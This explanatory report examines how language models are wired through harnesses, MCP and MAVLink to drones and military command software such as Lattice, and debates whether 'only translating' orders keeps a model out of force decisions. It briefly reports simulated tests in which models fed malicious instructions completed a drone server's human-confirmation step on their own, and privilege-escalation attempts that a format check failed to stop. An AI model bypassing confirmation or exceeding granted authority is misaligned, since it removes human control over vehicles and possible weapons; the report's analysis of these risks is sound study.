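# Language models as command interfaces to sensors, drones and counter-drone systems

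## How a language model gives orders to a machine

A plain-language command interface is software that lets a person direct a drone, a camera or a weapon system by speaking or typing ordinary sentences. Its central component is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. The model turns the person's sentence into a structured command, which other programs carry out.

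Armed forces want such interfaces mainly so that one operator can direct many vehicles. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley, opened a prize contest worth up to $100 million for software that can direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. DIU (2026) describes this software as an orchestrator that takes in what a commander wants, by voice, text or touch, and turns it into actions by the machines.

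### The tool-call loop

On its own, a language model produces only text. It computes which short piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats. A chatbot only shows the result to a person, so no camera moves when it writes "turn the camera north".

A language model can give orders to a machine through a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that names a function and supplies the values it needs. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025), a study of research papers and open-source drone projects, gives an example in which "Please fly over the building complex and take photos" becomes {fly, to: coords, action: photo}. A program can process the second version, and a person can still make out the order.

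A language model gives orders to a machine through a harness, the program that runs the model and carries out the function calls it produces. Suppose an operator wants a drone to inspect a bridge if it has enough charge. The harness first assembles a prompt from the operator's request and the name, purpose and inputs of each available function. One function might return a drone's battery level, and another might send the drone to a point on the map. The model then produces a call to the battery function, with the drone's number filled in. The harness checks that the function exists and that the number belongs to a real drone, runs the function, and gets back, say, 62 per cent. It adds that figure to the prompt and runs the model again. The next output may be a call to send the drone to the bridge or a message to the operator that the charge is too low. The loop ends when the model produces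 no further call or when the harness reaches a limit set by its developer.

The model can act only through the functions the harness provides. It cannot switch on a searchlight unless the harness offers a function for that, or one broad enough to run arbitrary code. If the harness requires a person's approval for every call, no command reaches the drone until someone clicks "approve". The model also keeps no record of the drone's state from one round to the next. It relies on what the harness put in the latest prompt, so if the battery reading there is old, the model will write a fluent plan based on outdated information.

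None of this requires changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. The function descriptions are text in the prompt. Developers already train general-purpose models to produce tool calls for web searches, calendars and databases, and the models can use the same ability to call a function that moves a boat. A company may retrain a model on military vocabulary, but the connection works without it. The same model file can help with homework or direct vehicles, depending on the software around it.

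### Vehicles, sensors and command software

The autopilot, at the far end of the chain, is the software that keeps a vehicle stable and carries out commands such as flying to a point. Many times a second, it compares the vehicle's position and tilt with their targets and corrects the motors. General-purpose chat models can take seconds to reply, which is far too slow for that work, so their orders usually enter one level above these corrections, as a place to go or an area to search.

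Command software usually sits between the operator and the autopilots. Operators use it to see sensor data and give tasks to vehicles and weapons. A well-known example is Lattice, from the American defence company Anduril. In *Team Players*, an article on plain-language control of naval robots, Strachan describes Lattice as a layer that combines sensor data and lets operators give autonomous systems high-level tasks. He counts it among products that already do part of an orchestrator's job, though they are not explicitly driven by plain language.

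Combining data from different sensors is difficult. A radar may report an object at a certain distance and bearing, a camera may show a small shape in roughly that direction, and a radio receiver may pick up a control signal from nearby. Sensor fusion merges these reports into one picture. The software predicts where each known object should be now, compares new reports with those predictions, and attaches each report to the object it fits best, or opens a new record if it fits none. A track is the running record of one object, including its position, speed and probable identity. Tasking means assigning a job to a sensor or vehicle, often by referring to a track, such as pointing a camera at track 214 or keeping a drone behind it. An effector, such as an interceptor, a gun or a jammer, acts on a target. It can also receive tasks through the command software, but this requires permissions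 that a camera does not need.

A language model can join this system without handling raw radar signals. The harness gives it the current tracks as lines of text ("track 214, probable quadcopter, 3 km north") and functions for assigning tasks. But if the fusion software has mistaken a large bird for a quadcopter, the prompt will list the bird as a quadcopter, and the model cannot detect the mistake from the text.

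An orchestrator also splits one intention into separate tasks for a mixed group of vehicles. The Pentagon's contest covers only this software. According to NextGen Defense, entrants supply no vehicles, and their software must work with existing ones after minimal modification and combine data from across the fleet in real time.

### One order to a group of boats

An orchestrator has to handle orders such as "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east." A USV is an uncrewed surface vessel, or robot boat, and a pod is a group of them. The table shows how a typical design handles this order, though real products may divide the work differently.

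| Stage | What the order has become | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" | A speech recogniser, often a separate trained model |
| Text to structured request | Function: move group. Group: all USV pods. Bearing: 90 degrees. Distance: 5,000 metres | The language model |
| Check | An acceptance, or an error message that goes back to the model | Ordinary software |
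| Request to coordinates | One destination for each boat | Ordinary software |
| Coordinates to motion | A heading and speed, then rudder and throttle settings | Each boat's autopilot |
| Report | Positions and status, then a sentence for the operator | Ordinary software collects the data; the language model words the sentence |

The step from request to coordinates is plain trigonometry. A boat that moves due east over a short distance keeps its latitude, and only its longitude changes. One degree of longitude spans about 111.3 kilometres at the equator and shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, so the software computes:

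new longitude = old longitude + 5 ÷ (111.3 × cos(latitude))

Moving 5 kilometres east changes the boat's longitude by about 0.054 degrees at 33 degrees north and about 0.090 degrees at 60 degrees north. A conventional program calculates this correctly every time, but a language model doing the arithmetic in its own text might not. This is a good reason to have the model output only "90 degrees, 5,000 metres" and leave the geometry to the function.

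The software then repeats the calculation from each boat's own position, and the pods keep their shape. In *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, Krishnan and Ting (2026) describe a tablet interface for small drones that they built in 2014, which at first did not give each drone its own destination. When an operator sent several drones to the same point, they all headed for exactly that coordinate and would collide there, so the developers added a small random offset for each drone, a fix they now call a hack. Their proposed new design has a separate planning layer that gives every drone its own final position, but they report no test results for it.

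Ordinary software can also deal with many of the obstacles that five kilometres of open water may contain, such as a sandbank or a ferry. Marine Technology News describes goal-based autonomy, in which the user states an aim, such as surveying an area, and the vehicle's software computes the waypoints and avoids known hazards. Shared control software for different boats is not new either. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), the university laboratory that helped develop one such package, reports that Navy operators used it to command four drone boats of two types during an exercise.

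The report back needs care because the first result the harness receives can only show that the boats have accepted the order. At 20 knots they need about eight minutes to cover 5 kilometres, and the later message confirming their arrival may never come. The 2014 tablet interface could not detect a crashed drone and went on showing its last reported position indefinitely. A language model working from similarly stale data would produce a reassuring sentence about a boat that had sunk. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports that the contest's rules require the software to work over intermittent connections and show operators realistically what they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control".

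Other orders rely more on the ordinary software. One of the contest's examples is an order for vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo". The model can turn that sentence into a condition and an instruction within seconds. The system then has to compare every track with the line for as long as the order stands. A simple geometric test does this more predictably and with less computation than repeated runs of a language model.

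Designers can hand over from the model to ordinary software at a different point from the one the table shows. Chen and colleagues sorted 74 research papers by the job that the language model does, and many papers fell under several headings. In 25 of them the model parses commands, as in the boat example. In 27 it generates control logic or flight commands, which can mean writing a script that goes straight to the flight controller. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) describes a narrower role in an industry bid for the Pentagon contest. According to unnamed people familiar with the bid, an OpenAI model would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, while another company's software would control the drones.

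### From joysticks to plain language

The oldest way to direct a drone is to fly it by hand with a pair of sticks, with one person flying each aircraft. Waypoints automated part of that work by letting the operator mark points on a map for the autopilot to fly between. Menus and buttons then let an operator direct several vehicles from one screen. In Krishnan and Ting's 2014 interface, modelled on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, the operator tapped one or more drones and then a destination. Buttons along the edge of the screen were for taking off, landing, hovering and a few other actions.

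Military robotics used speech before it used today's language models. Strachan describes the Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, a US Army research system that used statistical classifiers to infer a soldier's intention from speech. Such classifiers assign each sentence to one of a set of known intentions. They can work well for phrases close to their training data, but a new kind of order generally requires new examples and more training.

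Around 2022 researchers began to use large language models to translate people's orders into commands for machines. Krishnan and Ting trace the work from Google's SayCan to Code as Policies. SayCan paired a language model with a second learned component that scored which actions a household robot could perform. In Code as Policies, the model wrote the robot's control code itself. In 2023 Vemprala and colleagues at Microsoft published *ChatGPT for Robotics*, a set of methods for prompting a chatbot to control robots and drones. That spring the software company Palantir released a product demonstration video in which a military operator typed into a chat window and had a drone sent to look at a suspected enemy vehicle. There were no published measurements of how often the system got an order right.

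Militaries are interested in language interfaces because adding drones now means adding operators. Breaking Defense reports that today's drones need at least one trained operator each for all but the most basic tasks. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group when the contest opened, wanted troops to command through plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Speech also leaves the hands and eyes free in combat, but it has to work over engine noise and gunfire, and Breaking Defense judges voice control to be probably the hardest part of the project. Strachan worries about the wording of commands, because robots need exact instructions, people phrase things loosely, and language models tend to fill the gaps with assumptions.

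Like plain-language commands, structured mission plans can lighten the operator's load. In September 2026 the US Navy tested software that converts a mission plan into a form an autonomous aircraft can use. Planners had already entered roles, timing, authorities and limits in their usual planning system, according to AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft*, which mentions no language model. For a mission that staff prepare hours ahead, a structured plan leaves less room for misunderstanding than a spoken sentence, but a spoken sentence is more useful when the plan has just failed.

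Since 2023, the models have become small enough to run on the vehicle itself. Krishnan and Ting note that a 2026 drone can run a model on board that handles both images and language, whereas their 2014 drones had only a handful of hand-written flight routines. Companies now sell language-based command as a product. iHLS's *Say the Word—and the Drones Move* describes an orchestrator from Scout AI that turns spoken instructions into mission plans for mixed groups of ground and air vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said in November 2026 that its own effort had advanced, though it will publish the contest's results only at the end.

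Everyday use lags well behind research. Chen and colleagues surveyed 52 drone developers in 15 countries, and 21 had tried to apply a language model. The study reports that 19.05 per cent of teams had deployed one, which matches four of those 21. The sample is small, but 43 of the 52 developers wanted the model to assist on board in a hybrid arrangement rather than control the aircraft directly.

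## The steps between a chatbot and a weapon

An integration step is software, a connection or a permission that someone must add before a model's output can have its next effect in the world. A chatbot can write "turn the camera north", but to move the camera it needs a harness with a camera function, a network link to the camera and a password that the camera accepts.

Retraining changes a model's weights, and every copy of the retrained model carries the change. An integration step leaves the weights alone and changes what other software does with the model's output. An administrator can often reverse an integration in minutes by cancelling a password, and nobody could find it by inspecting the model. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) of the University of California, Irvine, connected eleven models from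 four providers to the same drone software without retraining any of them.

### The chain by function

The table sorts the steps by function. Projects can merge some of them or take them in a different order.

| Step | What someone adds | Public documentation or permission? | Civilian uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | An account with a developer, or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run | Public, though an account means accepting the developer's terms | Everything people use chatbots for |
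| Harness with tool descriptions | A program that offers functions to the model and runs its calls | Public documentation is enough | Web search, calendars, databases |
| Connection to an autopilot or command software | A link that carries commands out and vehicle status back | Public for open-source autopilots; commercial command software usually needs an account and a licence | Surveying, inspection, farming |
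| Live tracks | A feed of the objects that sensors have detected | The owner of the sensors usually has to grant access | Air traffic and shipping displays |
| Authority to task vehicles | Credentials that let the program assign jobs as well as read data | The operator of the fleet must grant it | Dispatching delivery or rescue drones |
| An effector that can receive tasks | An interceptor, gun or jammer connected to the command software | The manufacturer and the armed force must agree; the interfaces are seldom public | Hardly any |
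| Engagement authority | Permission to use force against a target | A military command must grant it, directly or under standing rules | None |
| Arming and release | Access to the weapon's own controls for making it ready and sending it at a target | The armed force controls access | None |

Every step up to and including the authority to task vehicles has civilian uses. A company that sends drones to look for lost hikers needs a model, a harness, a link to its aircraft, a picture of other air traffic and permission to dispatch them. A supplier of any of these parts would have to ask who the customer was to learn that an order was for military use.

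Live tracks of other objects are easy to confuse with a drone's reports about itself. Ramos Silva and Burke's interface gives a model the drone's own position, attitude, speed and health, but nothing about other objects in the sky. A military customer may obtain that information by contract. Janes' *UK Strategic Command explores AI-based force protection under Project TALOS* describes a British deal with Anduril worth £3.8 million over two years. The deal included connecting Lattice to the defence ministry's own sensor-integration software. It also covered a perimeter security system and support, so the price of the software link alone is unknown.

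Authority to task is separate from the connection because a program can have permission to read data without permission to give commands. Ramos Silva and Burke's server has a read-only level that lets a program follow a mission but not change it. If command software had the same restriction, a language model could describe an approaching aircraft to an operator but not point a camera at it.

The word "arm" is also confusing because it has two meanings. In drone software, arming a vehicle means letting its motors turn, which the pilot of a camera drone does before every flight. Arming a weapon means making it able to cause damage. An "arm" command in a list of drone functions is therefore not evidence of a weapon. Engagement authority is permission from a commander or standing rules, not a piece of software. A system may record that permission as a setting, but a technically valid command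 can still be unauthorised.

### Every model to every vehicle

The connection to the vehicle used to mean custom engineering each time. Ramos Silva and Burke call this the N × M problem. With N models, M kinds of vehicle and a separate bridge for each pair, engineers must build N × M bridges. If every model and every vehicle connects to a shared standard instead, each needs only one connector:

separate bridges: N × M

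shared standard: N + M

Linking eleven models to two autopilots takes 22 bridges if every pair needs its own, but only 13 connectors if each model and each autopilot connects to a common interface. With 50 models and 40 kinds of vehicle, it takes 2,000 bridges or 90 connectors. Ramos Silva and Burke needed even fewer parts. Models from one provider share a format, so their harness has one thin adapter per provider, and a single server handles both autopilots.

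Such sharing was rare among the 22 earlier systems they surveyed. Twelve depended on a particular model, so changing the model would have required new code or new prompts. Eight could accept different models, but only through software specific to each project. One used an open standard, and the last was described in too little detail to classify.

On the model's side, the shared standard is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 and gave to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in 2025. A developer writes a server with a set of tools, such as drone functions, and describes each tool in a machine-readable form. When a harness connects to the server, it requests a list of every tool's name, purpose and inputs. It converts the list to the model provider's format and sends it to the model with the operator's request. The tool-call loop then runs as usual,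 except that the server checks and executes each call.

The model never uses the protocol, so switching models changes only the translation in the harness, not the drone server. The drawback is a long prompt. The descriptions of Ramos Silva and Burke's drone tools take up about 22,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and the harness resends them every round. This is affordable because providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

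On the vehicle's side, the standard is MAVLink, a set of message formats for uncrewed vehicles. A ground station uses it to send commands such as "take off" or "fly to this coordinate", and the vehicle sends back its position, battery level and flight mode. The two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, both support it. According to the projects' own unaudited figures, more than a million vehicles use it, including boats and ground vehicles. The two autopilots differ in many details, which the server handles so that the model does not have to. Drones from DJI, the large Chinese manufacturer, use the company's own interface and would need a separate adapter.

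Neither standard requires a person to approve a command. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person *should* always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, so a developer can leave the person out without breaking the protocol. The specification uses "must", which marks a requirement, for the bookkeeping data attached to each request.

The protocol also leaves the server to check whether a command is permissible. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a test on small devices in which the protocol's format check stopped none of 138 attempts to gain unauthorized powers. A stricter scheme, which also declared what each caller could do and within what range, stopped all 138.

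*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Bologna, describes a similar bridge for drone swarms. Every drone, sensor and planning service has a machine-readable entry in a directory. A language model searches the directory through a Model Context Protocol server and calls what it finds there, and the commands reach simulated drones over MAVLink. Engineers can add a new type of drone without changing the software that manages the swarm. But the connection does not filter out bad commands, and the six models tested struggled even with simple swarm tasks unless they had planning tools and run-time checks.

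### What 98 tools cover

Ramos Silva and Burke's server gives a public measure of how much of a drone's software a language model can reach. Its 98 tools cover 223 of the 238 functions in MavSDK, the standard software library for sending MAVLink commands. Some tools cover several functions each, because a longer list of tools would crowd the prompt. For example, six tools cover 36 camera functions. Of the 15 functions left out, nine duplicate other data streams, four have a more general replacement, and two do not work in the library's own server.

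The code covers 223 functions, or 94 per cent of the library, but the evidence that it works is more limited. The researchers ran 61 of the 98 tools against autopilot software flying a simulated aircraft, and models chose 58 of them during the scored tests. The study had no evidence specific to three of the tools. The researchers warn against reading 223 as the number of functions validated in flight. They also flew only multirotors, although the server includes commands for other types of aircraft.

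To connect the parts, the researchers had to add a tool for waiting, which the standard library lacks. Without it, a model would send the take-off command and then immediately send the drone to its destination, before it had gained height. Heights also caused errors, because one part of the software may measure them from sea level and another from the launch point. Five times during development, this mismatch turned "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground.

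Later users can skip much of this work. Ramos Silva and Burke themselves started from another developer's open-source server with ten tools, wrote their additions with AI programming tools, and published the result. Someone with a compatible drone can now set up the harness and the connection to the autopilot largely by downloading and configuring software.

### Lattice's developer interface

Anduril also invites outside developers to connect software to Lattice, but the company controls access. Anduril's *Principles* divides the data into entities, tasks and objects. An entity is anything in the world that matters to an operator, such as a friendly drone or an unknown aircraft. An object is stored data, such as a file.

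According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, a task can go to a machine, a group, a software service or a human. Each machine that accepts tasks has a catalogue of the kinds it can perform, and Anduril's older documentation states that Lattice will not send it any other kind. The examples in the guides are reconnaissance jobs, such as identifying something by sight or investigating a location. Lattice could presumably task an effector the same way, through a catalogue entry for acting on a target, but none of the examples show this. Anduril tells developers to settle their project's task types with a company representative, although organisations can also publish their own definitions.

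Outside software can collect from Lattice the tracks that sensor towers have produced and send back tasks that refer to them. Anduril's *Building with Lattice* lists generative AI that synthesises the track picture as one service a developer might build. A language model could therefore connect to Lattice through the ordinary developer interface.

The guides are less definite about operator approval. According to Anduril's *Integrate an agent*, an operator usually assigns tasks through Lattice's own screens, but *Command agents and operate on tasks* allows a task's author to be either a person or a software system. Lattice then records the task as sent, received, acknowledged, accepted, under way, and finished or failed. None of these states is an approval by a second person. The receiving machine can reject a task, for example if it is unable to carry it out. An operator can request a cancellation,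 but once the task has reached the machine, the machine's software may accept or reject that request.

A developer who follows only the published task sequence will not get a second person's approval by default. A customer can require approval in the application that creates the task or in the weapon's own controls. The guides describe how messages travel and do not show that Lattice fires weapons without a person's consent.

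Anduril restricts access to Lattice more than its publicity suggests. When it released the developer kit in December 2024, an executive told Breaking Defense (2024) that other companies could now build on Lattice without relying on Anduril, but developers have to request an account. The free test environments in Anduril's *Lattice Sandboxes* contain simulated data and last at most 12 hours. The April 2025 licence lets Anduril withdraw permission to use the kit and gives it sole authority to decide which uses are compatible with its technology. Users must also obey US export law. A developer can move a finished application from the test environment to a working Lattice system, but would presumably need new credentials and the consent of whoever runs that system.

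### Do only a few steps remain?

The conclusion that only a few steps remain between an ordinary chatbot and a weapon depends on four assumptions: existing models can use the tools, the links to the vehicles exist, the outstanding permissions are formalities, and a weapon can be tasked like any other machine.

There is good evidence that existing models can use the tools. Eleven unmodified models flew simulated missions through Ramos Silva and Burke's server, with varying success.

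Many civilian drones also have these links. Military vehicles are harder to reach because they may use encrypted radios with little capacity, which an enemy will try to jam. Ramos Silva and Burke used a private network over the internet and, in most tests, models in distant data centres. But if an operator's console already reaches the vehicle, the model can run beside the console and send its short commands over the existing link. This works well where the console has a powerful computer or a reliable connection to one. Elsewhere the model must run on whatever hardware is available, and it may be slow. Median decision times were 14.5 to 35.3 seconds for models on the researchers' consumer laptop, compared with roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds for the eleven main models.

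Security accreditation is an official decision that a system may operate on a military network, and the review behind it can find real faults. Before Ramos Silva and Burke closed off their network, one of their simulated drones would have accepted commands from the open internet. Their server later passed all 29 of their own attack tests, but no outside team has tried to break in. Large contractors can run into trouble too. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025) reports that a US Army memo criticised a joint product of two of them. An official may accept a known risk, and a small addition to an approved system may need a shorter review, but someone still has to take responsibility for the decision.

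Safety certification is even less settled. Ramos Silva and Burke regard certifying a model that commands vehicles and can respond differently to the same order as an open problem, and they leave each vehicle's airworthiness to its operator. Certifying the limits around the model instead would avoid part of the problem. Their server rejects any command that exceeds fixed bounds on height, speed and area. Such bounds control where a drone flies, but they cannot establish whether an object there is a lawful target. Confirmation prompts can also fail. In the simulated tests, some models that had received malicious instructions completed the server's confirmation procedure without any human involvement. An armed force might still accept an uncertified system on a cheap drone over a battlefield, although it would not accept one over a city.

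Weapons are harder for an outsider to task than other machines, because manufacturers and armed forces do not normally publish how a launcher receives its commands, and export laws restrict who may have such information. For an armed force, the connection between command software and weapons may already be under way. The US Army has chosen Lattice as the backbone for the counter-drone part of an air-defence command system. Munoz reports in *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme* that Anduril says the software will manage sensor fusion and automated fire control "from detection to defeat". Munoz mentions no language model, but a system of this kind brings tracks and effectors together whether or not anyone adds one.

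The number of remaining steps also depends on what counts as one. Ramos Silva and Burke's server looks like a single connection from the outside, but every command goes through nine stages before it runs, including checks on the caller's permissions, the height limit and the flight boundary. The server could therefore count as one step or nine. The steps also vary in size, since installing a published server may take hours, while a security review or a new weapons interface may take years.

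The remaining steps depend just as much on where someone starts. A hobbyist with a suitable drone needs a model, a harness and a connection to fly it by typed orders, and published software supplies most of the harness and connection. The hobbyist still has no effector, no engagement authority and no access to a weapon's controls. A developer in a Lattice test environment also has tracks and vehicles to task, but all are simulated.

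An air-defence unit already has sensors, weapons and firing procedures that work under human operators. It can have a language model summarise the tracks by adding the model, a harness and a read-only connection. Letting the model assign tasks as well requires one more permission. If the command software handles pointing a camera and launching an interceptor as two entries in the same list, the technical difference between them could be a single setting. A commander would still have to decide whether to let the model launch interceptors. Armed forces do not generally publish enough about their systems for an outsider to tell whether any of them works this way.

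## Translating an order and deciding what to do

Suppliers of language models can try to keep their products out of decisions about weapons by limiting them to translation. The model would convert a commander's words into a form that machines can process, and people and other programs would decide what the machines do. On this view, a model that only translates takes no part in the use of force.

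The claim that translating an order is separate from deciding what to do became prominent in February 2026, when the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI's technology was part of the Pentagon's contest for an orchestrator. Ten months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a conference on modern conflict, "I don't think most of the world wants AI making weapons decisions." He did not expect OpenAI to help build an AI weapons platform in the foreseeable future, but he would not rule it out. If the claim is true, an OpenAI model could pass orders to military drones without contradicting what he said.

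### The contest and its stages

The Defense Innovation Unit opened the contest on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command. The group had taken over the work of Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of autonomous drones quickly. Replicator missed a key delivery goal, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Earlier Navy projects with groups of robots were modest, including one that put about a dozen autonomous boats through very simple manoeuvres and another that used choreographed manoeuvres.

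Companies had twelve days to enter, and Breaking Defense reports that those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days of being notified. The contest proceeds in sprints of increasing difficulty. A company that fails a sprint drops out, and no company can join after the first sprint starts. DIU promised strong performers immediate follow-on contracts, so the contest also helps the Pentagon choose what to buy.

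The early work involves only software, and live vehicles come later. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon's description of the later stages includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* lists five phases and describes the last as engagement, meaning an attack on a target. However, "launch to termination" could also describe a whole mission, from launch to the end of the flight.

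Still, the contest is clearly connected to the use of force. Michael Dodd, then DIU's acting deputy director, said in the launch announcement that the interface would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". An armed force also wants its defensive weapons to be lethal, so the Los Angeles Times goes a little too far when it concludes from his remark that the purpose is offensive.

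### The entrants and their roles

OpenAI confirmed some of its involvement on the record. A spokesperson said that two existing partners had chosen to include its open-weight model in their bids, but that the company had not submitted its own bid and would have only a cursory role. The spokesperson added that if the Pentagon selected one of the partners, OpenAI would ensure that any use of its tools followed its usage policies.

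Reporters also reviewed a bid document dated 25 January. The defence contractor Applied Intuition led this bid and would provide the swarm interface and some digital commands. Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and the start-up Noda AI would supply the orchestration software that controls the drones.

The claim that OpenAI's model would only translate orders comes from two anonymous sources, who said it would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. The Decoder's retelling presents this as a limit OpenAI explicitly set for itself, but the spokesperson's reported statements contain no such commitment. Other unnamed sources said OpenAI had not yet decided how far it would go.

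A graphic in the bid document suggests a larger role for OpenAI's software. It places the software between the operator and the machines, in a section titled "Orchestrator", and shows it handling command and control. The graphic is weak evidence of what the software will do, and a description from anonymous sources is not much stronger.

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also entered the contest, according to unnamed people in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The Decoder reports that the two companies are working together on the whole project, so they could not defend all their work on it by saying they only translate orders. Neither company nor DIU immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment (2026). Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to unnamed people in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During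 Pentagon Feud* (2026).

Some defence officials told reporters that the military should use generative AI only to translate, not to control how drones behave. Several people familiar with the contest worried about software that turned speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop. But the Pentagon, in an AI strategy published the same month as the contest, seeks to use AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to targeting.

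The contest was supposed to take six months, but on 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced progress and no results. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators had tested entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles. Neither ExecutiveGov nor Newsroom America names an entrant or reports whether anyone had reached the stages about targets, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the bid with OpenAI's model was still in the contest or what the model did in the tests.

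### What the translation argument needs

The argument for treating translation as harmless has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model only outputs instructions.
2. The operator's order fixes what those instructions are.
3. Therefore the model decides nothing.

Here, a program "decides" something when an order allows several outcomes and the program's output determines which one happens. A model can decide in this sense without having intentions.

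Every language model connected to a machine only outputs instructions, and one that picked targets on its own would too. The argument therefore depends on whether the order determines those instructions.

Even if a language model only translates orders and decides nothing, it can still be part of the use of force, just as a field radio is part of an attack if it carries the order to fire. A language model can also change the order by mistake. If a commander sends pod two and the model writes "pod ten", the wrong boats may end up facing an enemy, even though nobody asked the model to decide anything.

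One way to test whether an order settles what the vehicles should do is to imagine two competent officers turning it into instructions, with the same map and vehicles. If their instructions would be the same, or would differ only in ways that matter to no one, a model doing their job is only translating. But if one officer would approach an unknown boat and the other would keep away, and neither has misunderstood the order, whoever writes the instructions is deciding how to treat that boat.

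### From "move east" to "protect the convoy"

The first three orders in the table are the Pentagon's examples for the contest. The other two are vaguer orders that a commander might give.

| Order | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" | The group, direction and distance | Speed, and whether "east" means true or compass east |
| "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" | The five craft and the shape, a diagonal line trailing to the left | Spacing, angle and which craft leads |
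| "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure" | A distance and two aims | Which vessel "that" is, whose radar matters, and which aim comes first if they conflict |
| "Search the bay and report" | A place and a general task | The boundary, thoroughness, what deserves a report, and how close to go to strangers |
| "Protect the convoy" | Whom to protect | What counts as a threat, how far escorts may go, what they may do, and when the job ends |

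Conventions can fill most of the gaps in the first two orders. Where a compass points 10 degrees away from true north, confusing true east with magnetic east would put a boat about 870 metres from its intended position after 5 kilometres. But the navy can choose one meaning in advance and program it into the software, which leaves the model nothing important to choose.

The order to shadow a vessel, which Strachan quotes from DIU, is harder because its two aims can conflict. The curve of the Earth limits how far a ship's radar can see a low object. A common approximation, with heights in metres, is:

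range in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √object height)

For a radar 25 metres above the water and a robot boat 1 metre high, the range is 4.12 × (5 + 1), or about 25 kilometres. At the ordered distance of 20 kilometres, the boat is within the radar's line of sight. Dropping back to 26 kilometres would take it out of sight but break the order on distance. The two officers could reasonably disagree about which is worse, so a model that writes only one of the two solutions sets the commander's priorities.

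Searching a bay involves a choice between speed and thoroughness. If each boat's sensors cover a strip of a certain width, the search takes roughly:

time = area ÷ (strip width × speed × number of boats)

Four boats moving at 20 kilometres an hour need 2.5 hours to search 100 square kilometres in strips 500 metres wide. With strips one kilometre wide, they need 1.25 hours but may miss small objects. A commander who acts on a report of "search complete" could be taking a very different risk in each case. The model would also have to decide whether to report a fishing boat and how to describe it, which could affect what the commander does next.

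An order to protect a convoy of ships leaves the most room for interpretation. Suppose a speedboat 2 kilometres away is heading for the convoy at 40 kilometres an hour and will arrive in three minutes. An escort drone could move into its path, or all the drones could stay close to the convoy and send the operator a warning. Both responses protect the convoy, but blocking the speedboat puts the people in it at greater risk. If the escorts have weapons and the software can task them, the possible responses also include an attack.

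Strachan points out that language models do not inherently understand international law, rules of engagement or the thresholds at which a conflict escalates. He thinks that people must spell out any authority they delegate, limit it and be able to take it back, and that the orchestrator should not infer it from an order. Software might infer too much authority from the word "protect", for example.

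Armed forces routinely give human subordinates vague orders, often because the officer on the spot may know things the commander does not. Lieutenant General Donovan of the autonomous warfare group wanted orchestrators to accept orders about "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". An order that describes an effect leaves the recipient to choose the means, so Strachan expects such software to handle broad operational aims as well as individual manoeuvres. The more fully an entrant's software handles broad aims, the less it can rely on orders to specify the instructions it issues.

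A precise order can still be dangerous. Strachan opens his article with a fictional scene in which a watch officer orders a group of underwater drones to "Strike XRAY" and gives an authorisation code. The order names the target and the action, so a language model translating it would have almost nothing to decide about whether to attack. But the officer has just relied on software that identified the target with a "ninety-eight percent match". In a real system, a language model might also write that kind of identification report, and so could influence the order before translating it. A claim about translation wouldn't cover that influence, because it happens before the officer speaks.

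### Ways to narrow the model's choices

Engineers can restrict the model to a fixed list of commands and use ordinary software to reject any other output. AI Spectrum India reports that DIU's requirements include a universal command format, "platform playbooks" from which the software selects actions, and logs for later review. If the list of commands lets vehicles move, follow and report but not attack, the model cannot use those commands to launch a weapon, even if it badly misunderstands an order. A customer can check this limit before using the system.

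A model that selects commands from a closed list has fewer choices than one that writes a plan from scratch, but it still has to decide which command to use. If the list contains "follow", "block" and "report", the software must choose which of them to apply to the speedboat.

The list can also lose information. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, describe a planning system for civilian drones in which a small language model extracts predefined items from a pilot's request, such as the start, destination and time limit. If the pilot adds "this is an urgent medicine delivery", the route planner doesn't receive that information because the list has no field for it. An order to search a bay "but keep away from the fishermen" could lose its second half in the same way.

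Orders can also leave out information the system needs. In one demonstration, a pilot asked the system to check the forests within 5 kilometres of Purdue University but did not say how many aircraft were available. The system assumed one. After seeing the proposed plan, the pilot typed that there were five, and the system revised the plan.

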